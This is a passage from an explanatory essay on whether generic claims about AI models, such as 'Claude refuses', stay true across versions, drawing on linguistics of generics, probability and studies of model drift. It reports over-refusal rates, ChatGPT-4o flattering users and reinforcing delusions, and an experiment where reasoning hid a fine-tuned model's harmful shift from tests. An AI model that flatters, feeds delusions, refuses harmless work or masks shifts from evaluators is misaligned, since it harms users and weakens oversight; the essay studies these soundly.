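All these scores come from the company that makes the models, and they leave out the production classifiers, which would stop some harmful responses. They can still be used to compare versions, because they appear side by side in one document. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, and its scores for older models differ from those in earlier system cards. Someone who took Fable 5's score from its own card and Fable 5.1's from the later one could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

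A company can also change refusals on purpose. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them, so OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less. The share of advanced requests left uncompleted fell from 42.7% with the older model to 5.0% with the newer one. A user who still believed that "OpenAI's cyber model refuses this sort of thing" would have been wrong about most such requests.

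### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for harmlessness, so testers also have to measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer. Early generations of Claude had a reputation for unnecessary refusals. When Anthropic introduced Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that previous models had often made them.

The 2026 models rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in Anthropic's tests. The requests covered the same 16 policy areas and seven languages, and Anthropic counted how many each model declined.

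| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests about 4.5 times as often as Fable 5.1, though it still answered more than 98% of them. The claim "Sonnet 5 refuses harmless requests" is therefore reasonable when comparing how overcautious the two models are, but misleading to someone who wants to know whether Sonnet 5 will help them.

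The system prompt made all four models safer, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. With it, Fable 5.1 gave almost five fewer harmful responses per hundred harmful requests and refused one more harmless request in every three hundred.

Fable 5.1's users may still run into unnecessary refusals despite its 0% result, because this test also left out the production classifiers, which Anthropic says still block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity work as a precaution. According to Anthropic, people who program with Fable 5.1 can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The latest biology safeguards react to harmless elementary and medical questions 85% less often than the original ones. These improvements are relative, so if the old safeguards interrupted a user ten times a week, a 60%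 reduction would still leave four interruptions. Anthropic also applied the new biology safeguards to Fable 5, so a complaint about that model could go out of date without a new version.

Even a low rate of unnecessary refusal can produce many complaints, because harmless requests are common. Suppose claude.ai users send 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects to Fable 5.1, and only ten are harmful. If we treat every harmless response to a harmful request as a refusal, the rates in the two tables imply that the model would refuse about ten harmful requests and 34 harmless ones. About three-quarters of its refusals would therefore be of harmless requests. If 100 of the requests were harmful, the share would be about a quarter. In the first case, a journalist who collected refusals from users would find mostly unjustified ones and might conclude that "Claude refuses harmless questions", although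 the model had answered more than 99% of them.

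## Whether a claim carries over to the next version

By November 2026, Anthropic had moved from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and none of the refusal rates above come from the newer model. How useful those rates are to Fable 5.2 users depends on what "Claude refuses" implies about future behavior and on what the two versions have in common.

Suppose that in March every version of an invented model family, Larch, refuses to name drug doses, and a nurse says "Larch refuses to name doses". The claim has no exceptions when the nurse makes it. In April the provider replaces all of these versions with one that names doses freely. Whether the nurse's sentence is true depends on what "Larch" means.

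| Reading of "Larch" | The sentence in March | The same sentence in April |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing product | True | False |
| Role | True of the model in service then | False of the model in service now |
| Kind, present versions only | True | False |
| Kind, as a lawlike generalisation | Possibly false already | False |
| Snapshot the nurse used | True | True, but about a model out of service |

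On the product reading, Larch is the same product but its behaviour has changed. On the role reading, no model has changed its behaviour, because a different model has taken over. On both readings, the nurse was right in March, but anyone who repeats the sentence in April is wrong. On the snapshot reading, the sentence stays true because the old weights would still refuse if anyone ran them, but that no longer helps a user who wants to know what Larch will do.

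If the sentence is read as lawlike, it is about versions of Larch in general, including later ones, so the April version is evidence that the nurse was already wrong in March.

### Why many theorists look beyond present members

If every current Supreme Court judge happened to have a prime Social Security number, the sentence "every Supreme Court judge has a prime Social Security number" would be true. According to Cohen's *Generics, Frequency Adverbs, and Probability*, the generic "Supreme Court judges have prime Social Security numbers" still wouldn't be. The generic seems to require that future judges will have prime numbers too, for example because a law demands it. Because of cases like this, many theorists look beyond a group's present members to explain what makes a generic true.

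Being true of every past and present member of a group isn't enough to justify a general claim either. Every American president so far has been a man, yet Ralston observes in *Generic Explanations for Generics* that "American presidents are male" is at best misleading, because it suggests that a president has to be male.

Generics also support conclusions about things outside the group they describe. We can conclude from "birds fly" that Dumbo the elephant would probably fly if he were a bird. "Most birds fly" doesn't support this conclusion, because it is only about birds that exist.

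Theorists disagree about what a generic covers besides present members. Schubert and Pelletier proposed in 1989 that it covers possible members, with more weight given to possibilities that fit the essential nature of things. Cohen objects that "spices are affordable" is true, although spices were extremely expensive for much of history and affordability is hardly essential to them. A refusal that a company can train into or out of a model is more like the affordability of spices than an essential property.

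Ralston treats the past as fixed and the future as open. A lawlike generic is true now only if something already settles how future members of the kind will turn out. Facts about raven genes can settle that unhatched ravens will be black, but nothing settles that future American presidents will be male. By this standard, the nurse's claim was true in March only if something already settled that later versions would refuse, and a policy that the provider could revise in April didn't settle that.

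### Cohen's condition of an even spread

Cohen's own account is less demanding, because he evaluates a generic only against possible futures in which the present pattern continues. "John jogs in the park" is about futures in which John keeps jogging about as often as now, so it doesn't become false in retrospect if he stops next year. Similarly, the April version of Larch wouldn't show that the nurse was wrong in March.

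But the pattern has to be homogeneous, meaning that the property holds evenly across time. If John jogs in the park every day for a month and then stays away for three years, "John jogs in the park" sounds odd. The judges fail this condition because the court's membership changes and nobody expects the next judges to have prime numbers. Cohen regards such sentences as defective, not simply false, because they presuppose an even pattern that doesn't exist, and *Generics and Mental Representations* (Cohen 2004) again treats homogeneity as a presupposition.

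Whether the nurse's sentence about Larch was true therefore depends on what people could expect in March. If the provider had already announced the change, the sentence has the same defect as the one about the judges. If Larch had refused for years and the change came without warning, the sentence was true. On Cohen's account, how long a pattern must last depends on the context. "This broadcast is frequently interrupted by commercials" calls for intervals of several minutes, and "Kate spends her holidays in Switzerland" for intervals of several years. It's unclear which interval suits a product that gets a new version every few months.

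Cohen's condition on subgroups, which rules out "books are paperbacks", makes no difference here because any property that all members share meets it. In March, the nurse's claim could therefore fail only the condition on time. The experiment by Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone counts against homogeneity across subgroups but doesn't bear on the condition on time.

According to Cohen, adding a word such as "usually" to a claim removes the condition that it hold across subgroups but keeps the condition that it hold over time. "Larch usually refuses" therefore still implies a lasting pattern, unlike "Every version now in service refuses."

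Cohen's account also explains why two names for the same model aren't always interchangeable. A computer computes the daily weather forecast. If today's forecast predicts a blizzard, it may be the main news item, but it doesn't follow that a computer computes the main news item, because on most days the news is about something else. Similarly, an alias and the snapshot it points to today can differ in what is generally true of them. A refusal typical of the snapshot may be untypical of the models the alias has pointed to over the past year.

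### Claims about present members only

Some theorists allow that a generic may describe only a group's current members. Sterken's main example, which Almotahari discusses in *Generic Cognition*, is a party whose guests must all have even Social Security numbers. A host helping to draw up the guest list says "Supreme Court justices have even Social Security numbers". If all the current justices do, Sterken's informants hear the sentence as true. Future justices don't matter, because the hosts only need to know whom they can invite. Someone choosing an assistant for a task this afternoon could likewise say "Larch refuses to name doses" and mean only the versions available today.

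Almotahari replies that this isn't a generic reading. He thinks the speaker has left out the words "all the", and he reports that the students and colleagues he informally surveyed preferred the sentence with those words in it. The dispute is partly about which sentences count as "generic". Both sides can agree that people sometimes use the sentence to talk about present members only.

Using a generic claim to report only past behavior can mislead. Ralston accepts that generics have a descriptive reading, on which they are "statements about how things have been up until now". "Firefighters wear protective clothing" may report what firefighters have typically done, or it may say that the job requires it. A speaker who has only seen many firefighters in protective clothing may intend the first meaning, while a listener takes the second and applies it to firefighters neither has seen. Similarly,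 a tester who says "Larch refuses" after trying the March versions may mean only that those versions refused, while a reader may expect later versions to refuse too.

Using the past tense can reduce this risk. Ralston cites the linguist Östen Dahl, who noticed in 1975 that "superpowers are referred to by abbreviations the first letter of which is 'U'" sounds like a condition for being a superpower. If the sentence is put in the past tense and "in the 1970s" is added, it is easy to read as a remark about the USA and the USSR. Similarly, "In March, GPT-4 refused such requests" is easy to read as a summary of what happened, whereas "GPT-4 refuses such requests" leads the reader to expect more refusals.

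A claim in the past tense can still have a lawlike meaning. Cohen thinks the sentence "moths were black in the industrial areas of Britain in the late 19th century" implies that moths would be black today if conditions were still the same. "GPT-4 refused such requests in 2023" can likewise imply that the 2023 models would refuse again if someone could run them.

The tense of the verb also doesn't always fix which model a sentence is about. O'Leary (2018), in *Constraints on the Evaluation Times of Noun Phrases*, describes work by the linguist Mürvet Enç on this point. A past-tense sentence about a president's foolishness may be about someone who was president then or someone who is president now. "The model behind ChatGPT refused my request last year" has the same two readings. Someone who says "GPT-4 refused" may also be reporting a single refusal.

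Speakers can also use "happen to", as in "Larch's current versions happen to refuse", to warn listeners not to count on the next version doing the same. The linguist Greenberg notes that researchers usually assume generics describe patterns that are stable over time and not accidental, but she finds that plural generics can be combined with this phrase.

### Projectible properties

A listener who hears that dogs have four legs and that Fido is a dog can reasonably conclude that Fido has four legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a conclusion defeasible, because it may be false even if the premises are true. Conclusions about a model's next version based on tested versions are also defeasible, and how reasonable they are depends on which property the claim is about.

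The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in the 1950s which properties support inferences from one case to the next. He called these properties projectible. Conducting electricity is projectible for copper, because finding that one piece conducts is good evidence that the next piece will, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence about the next man.

He also showed that the form of the evidence can't explain the difference. We can adapt his argument to Larch with an invented word, "shrefuses". A version shrefuses if it came out before April and refuses to name doses, or came out in April or later and names them. In March, every tested version both refuses and shrefuses. But projecting "refuses" predicts that the April version will refuse, while projecting "shrefuses" predicts that it will name doses.

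Goodman's solution was to prefer properties that people have often projected successfully before, which favours "refuses". A property with a date built into it seems contrived when applied to emeralds or copper, but it may describe a commercial product more accurately, since a company can decide in February to change its policy in April. Someone who knew about that decision would be right to project "shrefuses".

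A result also has to be stable within one version before anyone can expect it in the next. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes research in which GPT models seemed to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Lin warns that apparent evidence of a psychological trait may be an artefact of the prompt, the settings or the model version.

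### What versions have in common

Shared pretraining is one reason to expect two versions of a model to behave similarly. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and a developer can produce several versions from the result. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two should share much of their knowledge. Yet in OpenAI's test of advanced cybersecurity requests, Sol completed almost none and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed almost all. Shared pretraining is therefore much weaker evidence that two versions will refuse the same requests than that they have the same knowledge.

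Versions may also follow the same published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models in general to behave, so they give some reason to expect a new model to refuse what its predecessor refused. They are less useful for predicting how often it will refuse. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both usually gave harmless responses, but Fable 5.1's share of harmful responses was about 1.7 times as high.

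If the refusals come from safeguards outside the model, a claim about them is likely to carry over as long as the provider keeps those safeguards. Anthropic put the same new biology safeguards on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a biology teacher who found that they rarely blocked harmless questions on one model had good reason to expect the same on the other. The teacher would lose that reason if Anthropic replaced the safeguards, even if the model stayed the same.

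### Four successes in four versions

People who know none of this can still count the versions that have behaved in a certain way. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a formula for such cases, the rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success in the next trial is:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If all four tested versions of Larch refuse, the probability that the next one will refuse is:

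(4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 5/6 ≈ 83%

The formula assumes that each version refuses with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others once *p* is fixed, and that all values of *p* were equally likely at the start. Four refusals make high values of *p* more credible, and the density becomes 5*p*⁴. Its mean is:

∫₀¹ *p* · 5*p*⁴ d*p* = 5/6

Even on these assumptions, a longer projection is much less certain. The probability that the next four versions will all refuse is 5/9, or about 56%.

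The calculation treats the versions as exchangeable, so that any order of the same results would be equally likely. That suits draws from an urn that nobody touches in between. A developer, however, looks at the last version, reads the complaints and changes the next one on purpose. Suppose a new version refuses with a probability of 99% if the developer keeps the rule against naming doses, and 5% if the developer drops it. If *q* is the probability that the developer drops it, the probability of a refusal is:

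(1 − *q*) × 0.99 + *q* × 0.05

This is about 90% if *q* is 0.1 and about 14% if *q* is 0.9. It equals 5/6 only if *q* is 1/6. The four earlier refusals may be weak evidence about *q*, and they may even raise it if users complained about them.

The versions may also be too similar to count separately. If one filter produced the refusals in all four, a tester has observed only one success, and the rule gives 2/3.

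In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's results, GPT-4 snapshots from June 2023, November 2023 and April 2024 all did worse on the reasoning problems when they reasoned step by step than when they answered immediately. From these three results, the rule of succession would have given a probability of 4/5 that the next snapshot would do worse too. The GPT-4o snapshot of May 2024 gained 17.5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning. A single miss doesn't refute an 80% forecast, which should be wrong one time in five. But GPT-4o belonged to a new generation, which was a good reason not to treat it as another sample from the same series.

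### Do abilities carry over better than tendencies?

"GPT-4 can write working code" seems more likely to hold for the next version than "Claude refuses to help with that". Customers pay for abilities, so developers have a strong reason to preserve them. Tendencies, such as refusing, are easier to change. The claude.ai system prompt removed most of Fable 5.1's harmful responses without changing its weights. OpenAI's further training of Sol had a similarly large effect in the opposite direction.

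Part of the difference between "can" and "refuses" claims comes from their wording. If "Larch can do this" means that some version has done it, no later version can make the claim false. "Larch refuses this" has no equally weak meaning, so a later version can more easily make it false. A fair comparison has to use "can" to mean reliable success.

Abilities can get worse from one version to the next, at least under some conditions. In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test, the score for immediate answers fell by 14.5 percentage points between the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o a month later. A product that relied on immediate answers to such problems would have lost accuracy in the upgrade, although GPT-4o was better when it reasoned first. A provider can also withhold an ability that remains in the weights, as Anthropic does with exploits in Fable 5.1.

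Some tendencies change very little between versions. On claude.ai, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 gave almost identical shares of harmless responses to harmful requests. Anthropic wants this tendency and tests for it before release, as it would test an ability. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5.5-Cyber's successor to refuse less often.

The argument is therefore sound for abilities that customers pay for, compared with tendencies that the developer doesn't care about or wants to remove. It is much weaker when the developer protects the tendency. Before relying on Larch's refusals in April, the nurse would do better to ask whether the provider considers them a safeguard or a nuisance than whether refusing is an ability or a tendency.

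## How much behaviour has changed under unchanged names

Since 2023, researchers have sent the same questions to the same model name weeks or months apart. Some answers reversed, while others barely changed. Some of the differences were no larger than those an unchanged model produces by chance.

### GPT-4 and prime numbers in 2023

In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave both versions of each model the same tasks in seven areas, including mathematics, sensitive questions, programming and the US medical licensing exam. Most people knew both GPT-4 snapshots simply as "GPT-4".

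In one task, the prompt asked the models to reason step by step and say whether a number was prime. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime and half were not. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that it had not lost mathematical capability, and the detailed figures support them. In June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite. Composites that it labelled correctly made up 49.9% of all answers, and primes that it wrongly called composite made up 48.8%. It was therefore right about 99.8% of the composites but only 2.4% of the primes, so its score depended almost entirely on how many of the test numbers were composite.

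GPT-4 had also stopped showing its work. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Asked about 17077, the March version tried possible divisors and correctly answered that the number is prime, whereas the June version just answered "No". Chen and colleagues repeated the test without asking for reasoning:

| GPT-4 version | Prompt without reasoning | Prompt with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
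| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% | 24.4 points |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% | 0.1 points |

When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell by only 8.6 points. The other 24.3 points of the 32.9-point fall came from losing the benefit of reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether a different prompt would have got the June version to write out the steps. If so, "GPT-4 can recognise primes" would still have been true in the sense that it could do so with a suitable prompt. But a program that relied on the March prompt would have been getting almost worthless answers by June.

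The same thing happened when the models had to count "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1, as with 13 (1² + 3² = 10, and 1² + 0² = 1). GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average reply shrank from more than 2,000 characters to 10.

GPT-4 also became better at questions that require combining several facts, less willing to answer sensitive questions, and more prone to formatting mistakes in code. ChatLog, an earlier project that Chen and colleagues cite, found that ChatGPT's scores on common benchmarks mostly shifted by less than 5%. Depending on the task, a test in 2023 could have shown GPT-4 improving, declining or staying much the same.

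### One name on a website and in an API

Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with the API and found that behaviour under one name can also differ between interfaces at the same time. They used 14 opening messages, such as a user's claim that adverts were answering their thoughts. Each message started one conversation with ChatGPT-4o and one with ChatGPT-5 through each interface, for a total of 56. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was willing to let the chatbot lead.

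Two research assistants graded each reply for four negative behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn, with the standard error in brackets.

| Model and interface | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
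|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

For ChatGPT-4o, the gap in negative behaviour is 5.3 points. If we treat the conversations as independent, its standard error is √(1.48² + 1.33²) ≈ 2.0, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For ChatGPT-5, the gap is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.8, which could easily be due to chance. The website therefore made ChatGPT-4o behave better, but it's unclear whether it affected ChatGPT-5's negative behaviour.

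The finding that ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API is less precise than it sounds. The API average was only 0.02 points of strength per turn, or about six points over 280 turns, so a few more suggestions there would have halved the ratio.

The website may not always have been running ChatGPT-4o. OpenAI had announced it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, but Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the API did this. The system prompt, safety filters and numerical precision of the weights could also have differed between the website and the API.

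ChatGPT-4o at first reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than on the website, but after about 15 turns it behaved similarly on both. On the website, its behaviour also varied by topic. Negative behaviour outweighed positive behaviour in all five conversations about conspiracies, but positive outweighed negative in three of the five conversations with a user who showed signs of mania or psychosis. The claim "ChatGPT-4o feeds delusions" therefore describes some conversations better than others.

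### One name in August and October 2025

The balance of positive and negative behaviour reversed over two months in gpt-5-chat-latest, OpenAI's alias for the GPT-5 snapshot in ChatGPT. In August, shortly after GPT-5's release, one of the researchers, Sam Paech, ran an automated test called SpiralBench and found about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the model under the same name through the API in early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative by a similar factor.

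This is a striking change, but the evidence for its size is limited. The comparison uses only the 14 of SpiralBench's 30 opening messages that both tests had in common, and GPT-5 did all the grading for it. The research assistants who graded the October conversations found only 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative (5.05 against 1.95), and there are no human grades for August. This doesn't make GPT-5 a bad grader, since its totals for positive and negative behaviour correlated more closely with each assistant's (0.65 and 0.67) than the assistants' did with each other's (0.52).

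ChatGPT-4o, from which OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update in April, behaved about the same through the API in August and October. If a difference between the two tests had caused the reversal, ChatGPT-4o's results would probably have changed too. More likely, OpenAI changed something behind gpt-5-chat-latest, either by pointing the alias to a new snapshot or by altering how it served the old one.

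Kirgis and colleagues found consistent behaviour under one of the two model names they studied, so they go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the model in service can change the next day. But nobody could have known in August which of the two results would still hold in October.

### Telling drift from noise

Because a model's output is partly random, it can give different answers in August and October even if nobody has changed it. Before attributing a difference to drift, a tester needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model, so that any difference between them is noise.

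Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and versions of them he had trained further. He used one set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, to check whether a model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between this set and a second one. Moving an unchanged model to another server also changed the result by up to about 3 points. On a test like this, a 3-point change between two months is weak evidence of drift.

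He also calculates the smallest drift that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. The 30 questions were enough to detect a drift of about 3 points in Qwen when it reasoned before answering. A separate set of 35 harmful requests was enough to detect only drifts of at least 11 to 23 points. A tester who used those requests and reported no change in refusals could easily have missed a 10-point fall.

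The problem is worse when a test is so expensive that testers run it only a few times. Suppose Larch, the invented model family, completes a difficult task in 3 of 10 runs in May and 6 of 10 in July. Its success rate has doubled, but if we randomly split the 20 results into two groups of ten, we would get a gap at least that large 37% of the time. A tester would need about 42 runs in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. Ten runs a month are still enough to show that Larch could sometimes do the task in both months.

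GPT-4's answers changed far more between versions in 2023 than repeated runs of one version would explain. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues found the same version gave different answers to only 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed.

### Changes behind a fixed identifier

Requesting a snapshot protects developers from changes to an alias, but it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examines how the form of a question affects models' answers to 20 moral dilemmas. The questions asked the model either to approve or to oppose an action, and put either "yes" or "no" first. An appendix compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in June and August 2026, using 768 trials under one identifier whose weights Anthropic says it doesn't change.

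| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning at low effort | 279 characters | 0 characters |
| Effect of the order of the options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of asking "approve" or "oppose", reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Two dilemmas about veterinary medicine | Answered | Refused |

Both effects are on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the form of the question made no difference. One roughly halved and the other stayed the same to three decimal places, so a tester who measured only the second would have found no drift. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because it is based on only 11 matched groups of answers, but two larger comparisons found falls between 41% and 48%.

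Huang also tested how consistently other models answered when given the same prompts again. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days, although its average position on the dilemmas hardly moved. A user who compared two of Luna's answers to the same prompt could therefore easily mistake random variation for a change in the model's behaviour.

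The cause of the changes in Sonnet 4.6 is unknown. Anthropic may change the software around the weights, but it says the effects are minor. Huang found no notice of a change and considers the loss of low-effort reasoning too large to count as minor. The requests went through a command-line program that added its own text, but only the dates and version numbers in that text changed.

"Sonnet 4.6 refuses to answer these veterinary dilemmas" was therefore false in June and true in August, although the name identifies a single snapshot. If the weights stayed the same, as Anthropic says, the sentence describes how Anthropic served the model in August and would be a poor guide to how the same weights behave elsewhere.

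### How reasoning can hide a shift

Changing how much a model reasons can also expose behaviour that earlier tests missed. Kaplan trained Qwen on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. He then repeated his questions about unnecessary resources with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

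| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave far fewer acceptable answers, and gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

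A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the shift. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much, though Kaplan is less certain of this result. If it is right, the model's arguments can't fully explain why the shift was hidden.

These shifts show that "this model hasn't changed" may be true at only one reasoning setting. Kaplan caused them deliberately in small models, so they don't show that any provider's update has had the same effect. When Sonnet 4.6 stopped reasoning at low effort, June tests that relied on that reasoning became a less reliable guide to its behaviour, even if its weights hadn't changed.

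### How much stayed the same in a month

There is also evidence of stability. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations through their consumer interfaces from September 13 to October 12, 2026: Mistral's Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Twice a day, each configuration scored the long-term effect of 40 actions by US presidents, on a scale from −5 to +5. The table shows the average difference between two scores for the same action.

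| Comparison | Most configurations | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral: 0.55 |
| Same configuration, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral: about 1.0 |
| Different configurations, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | The two Opus settings: 0.38 |

Except for Mistral, each configuration stayed closer to its own earlier scores than to a different model's scores on the same day. The rise from the first row to the second is only partly due to time. Scores on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores on the same day, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the actions every day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points.

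The figures for 25 days come from only five pairs of dates, because the experiment lasted 30 days. They are also averages, and a quarter of the actions shifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points. The chatbots also scored 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5, and those scores drifted less over the month or not at all. These results don't show whether refusals or programming ability were equally stable.

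Even in this fairly stable month, Vasilyev found three changes in the services. Mistral moved his account to a new interface on September 27, after which its chatbot gave milder scores with less confidence. This explains most of Mistral's drift. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its training cutoff, but on six days it gave August. On those days, its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but the simultaneous changes suggest that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

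Opus 5 scored actions differently on five days between September 15 and 21. At the high effort setting, it scored 8.0% of actions as zero on those days, compared with 0.3% on the other days before September 22. At the maximum setting, the share was 14.3%, compared with 2.5%. Its scores returned to normal on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev doesn't know why they had changed.

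A tester who compared Opus 5's scores on September 13 and October 12 would have missed this episode. One who started on September 19 would have seen a large change by October and might have mistaken the model's return to its usual behaviour for a lasting update. The comparison of gpt-5-chat-latest in August and October 2025 has the same weakness, because tests on two dates can't show whether either result was typical of the weeks around it.

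## How readers interpret generic claims

Most people who hear about a test of a model read only a sentence or two about it. A tester who gets refusals in half the trials may consider it true to write "Larch refuses to name drug doses", but readers may expect a refusal nearly every time. Psychologists have found this kind of gap in experiments with sentences about invented animals.

### What people accept and what they infer

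*Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) compares how common a property must be for people to accept a generic with how common they think it is after hearing one. In the first experiment, as described in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022), the researchers randomly divided participants into two groups. One group read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. The other group read a statement with a percentage (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90), such as "30% of lorches have purple feathers", and judged whether the generic was true or false.

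The first group's estimates averaged about 95%, and the second group's scores averaged about 70%. It would be easy to mistake 70% for the lowest prevalence that people require, but each score was the average of all the percentages at which a participant had answered "true". Someone who accepted the generic at 50% and above scored:

(50% + 70% + 90%) ÷ 3 = 70%

Even someone who accepted every generic scored 50%, so some people accepted generics about traits that were much rarer than the average suggests. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) mention acceptance when as few as 10% of a category had the trait. The scoring method alone doesn't explain the gap between the two averages, because they were about the same for sentences with "most", such as "Most morseths have silver fur".

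Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and added a prevalence of 100%. The gap was again large, at 1.98 standard deviations compared with the equivalent of 1.60 in the original. They then asked another 213 adults about either animals or groups of people on an imaginary island, and found a similar gap for both. Participants in a separate study without generics expected the groups of people to vary more than the animals, but people who read generics inferred about the same prevalence for both.

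The same 2010 paper found that people accept generics more readily when the property is dangerous or distinctive. However, its descriptions of dangerous properties, such as silver fur that sheds particles "that make it impossible to breathe", were longer than the neutral ones, and the study did not separate danger from distinctiveness, so it was hard to tell what caused the effect. Cella and colleagues matched the lengths more closely and still found a gap between acceptance and inference for both dangerous and neutral properties. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed in three experiments that danger affects acceptance, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

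People who accept a claim about danger don't necessarily expect the danger to be common. Cella and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Prasada and others in which participants estimated lower prevalence for generic claims about dangers than for other generic claims about familiar animals and objects. Participants took "ticks carry Lyme disease" to describe what ticks are disposed to do. Similarly, a reader who accepts "this assistant leaks passwords" may not expect a leak in most conversations.

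### Research titles and health headlines

Scientists often describe their own results with generics. Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues examined 1,149 articles from 11 psychology journals for a 2019 paper. They report in *How scientists communicate*, their summary in TheScienceBreaker, that 79% of the articles contained at least one generic about the results in the title, abstract or other short summary. Clelland and Haigh (2025) give the figure as almost 90% in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*.

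DeJesus and colleagues also tested how readers respond to titles such as "Group discussion improves lie detection". According to Clelland and Haigh, readers generally considered findings described with a generic more important, but considered them more conclusive or more widely applicable in only some experiments. In four experiments, changing "improves" to "improved" made no difference to how important the finding seemed. A difference appeared when participants saw both versions and had to choose the more important finding, a comparison newspaper readers rarely get to make.

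Clelland and Haigh did a similar experiment with 101 adults and 18 real headlines about treatments, such as "Stroke Patients Recover Arm Use With Virtual Reality". Each participant saw six headlines unchanged, six in the past tense, and six with the word "some".

| Average rating | Generic | Past tense | With "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
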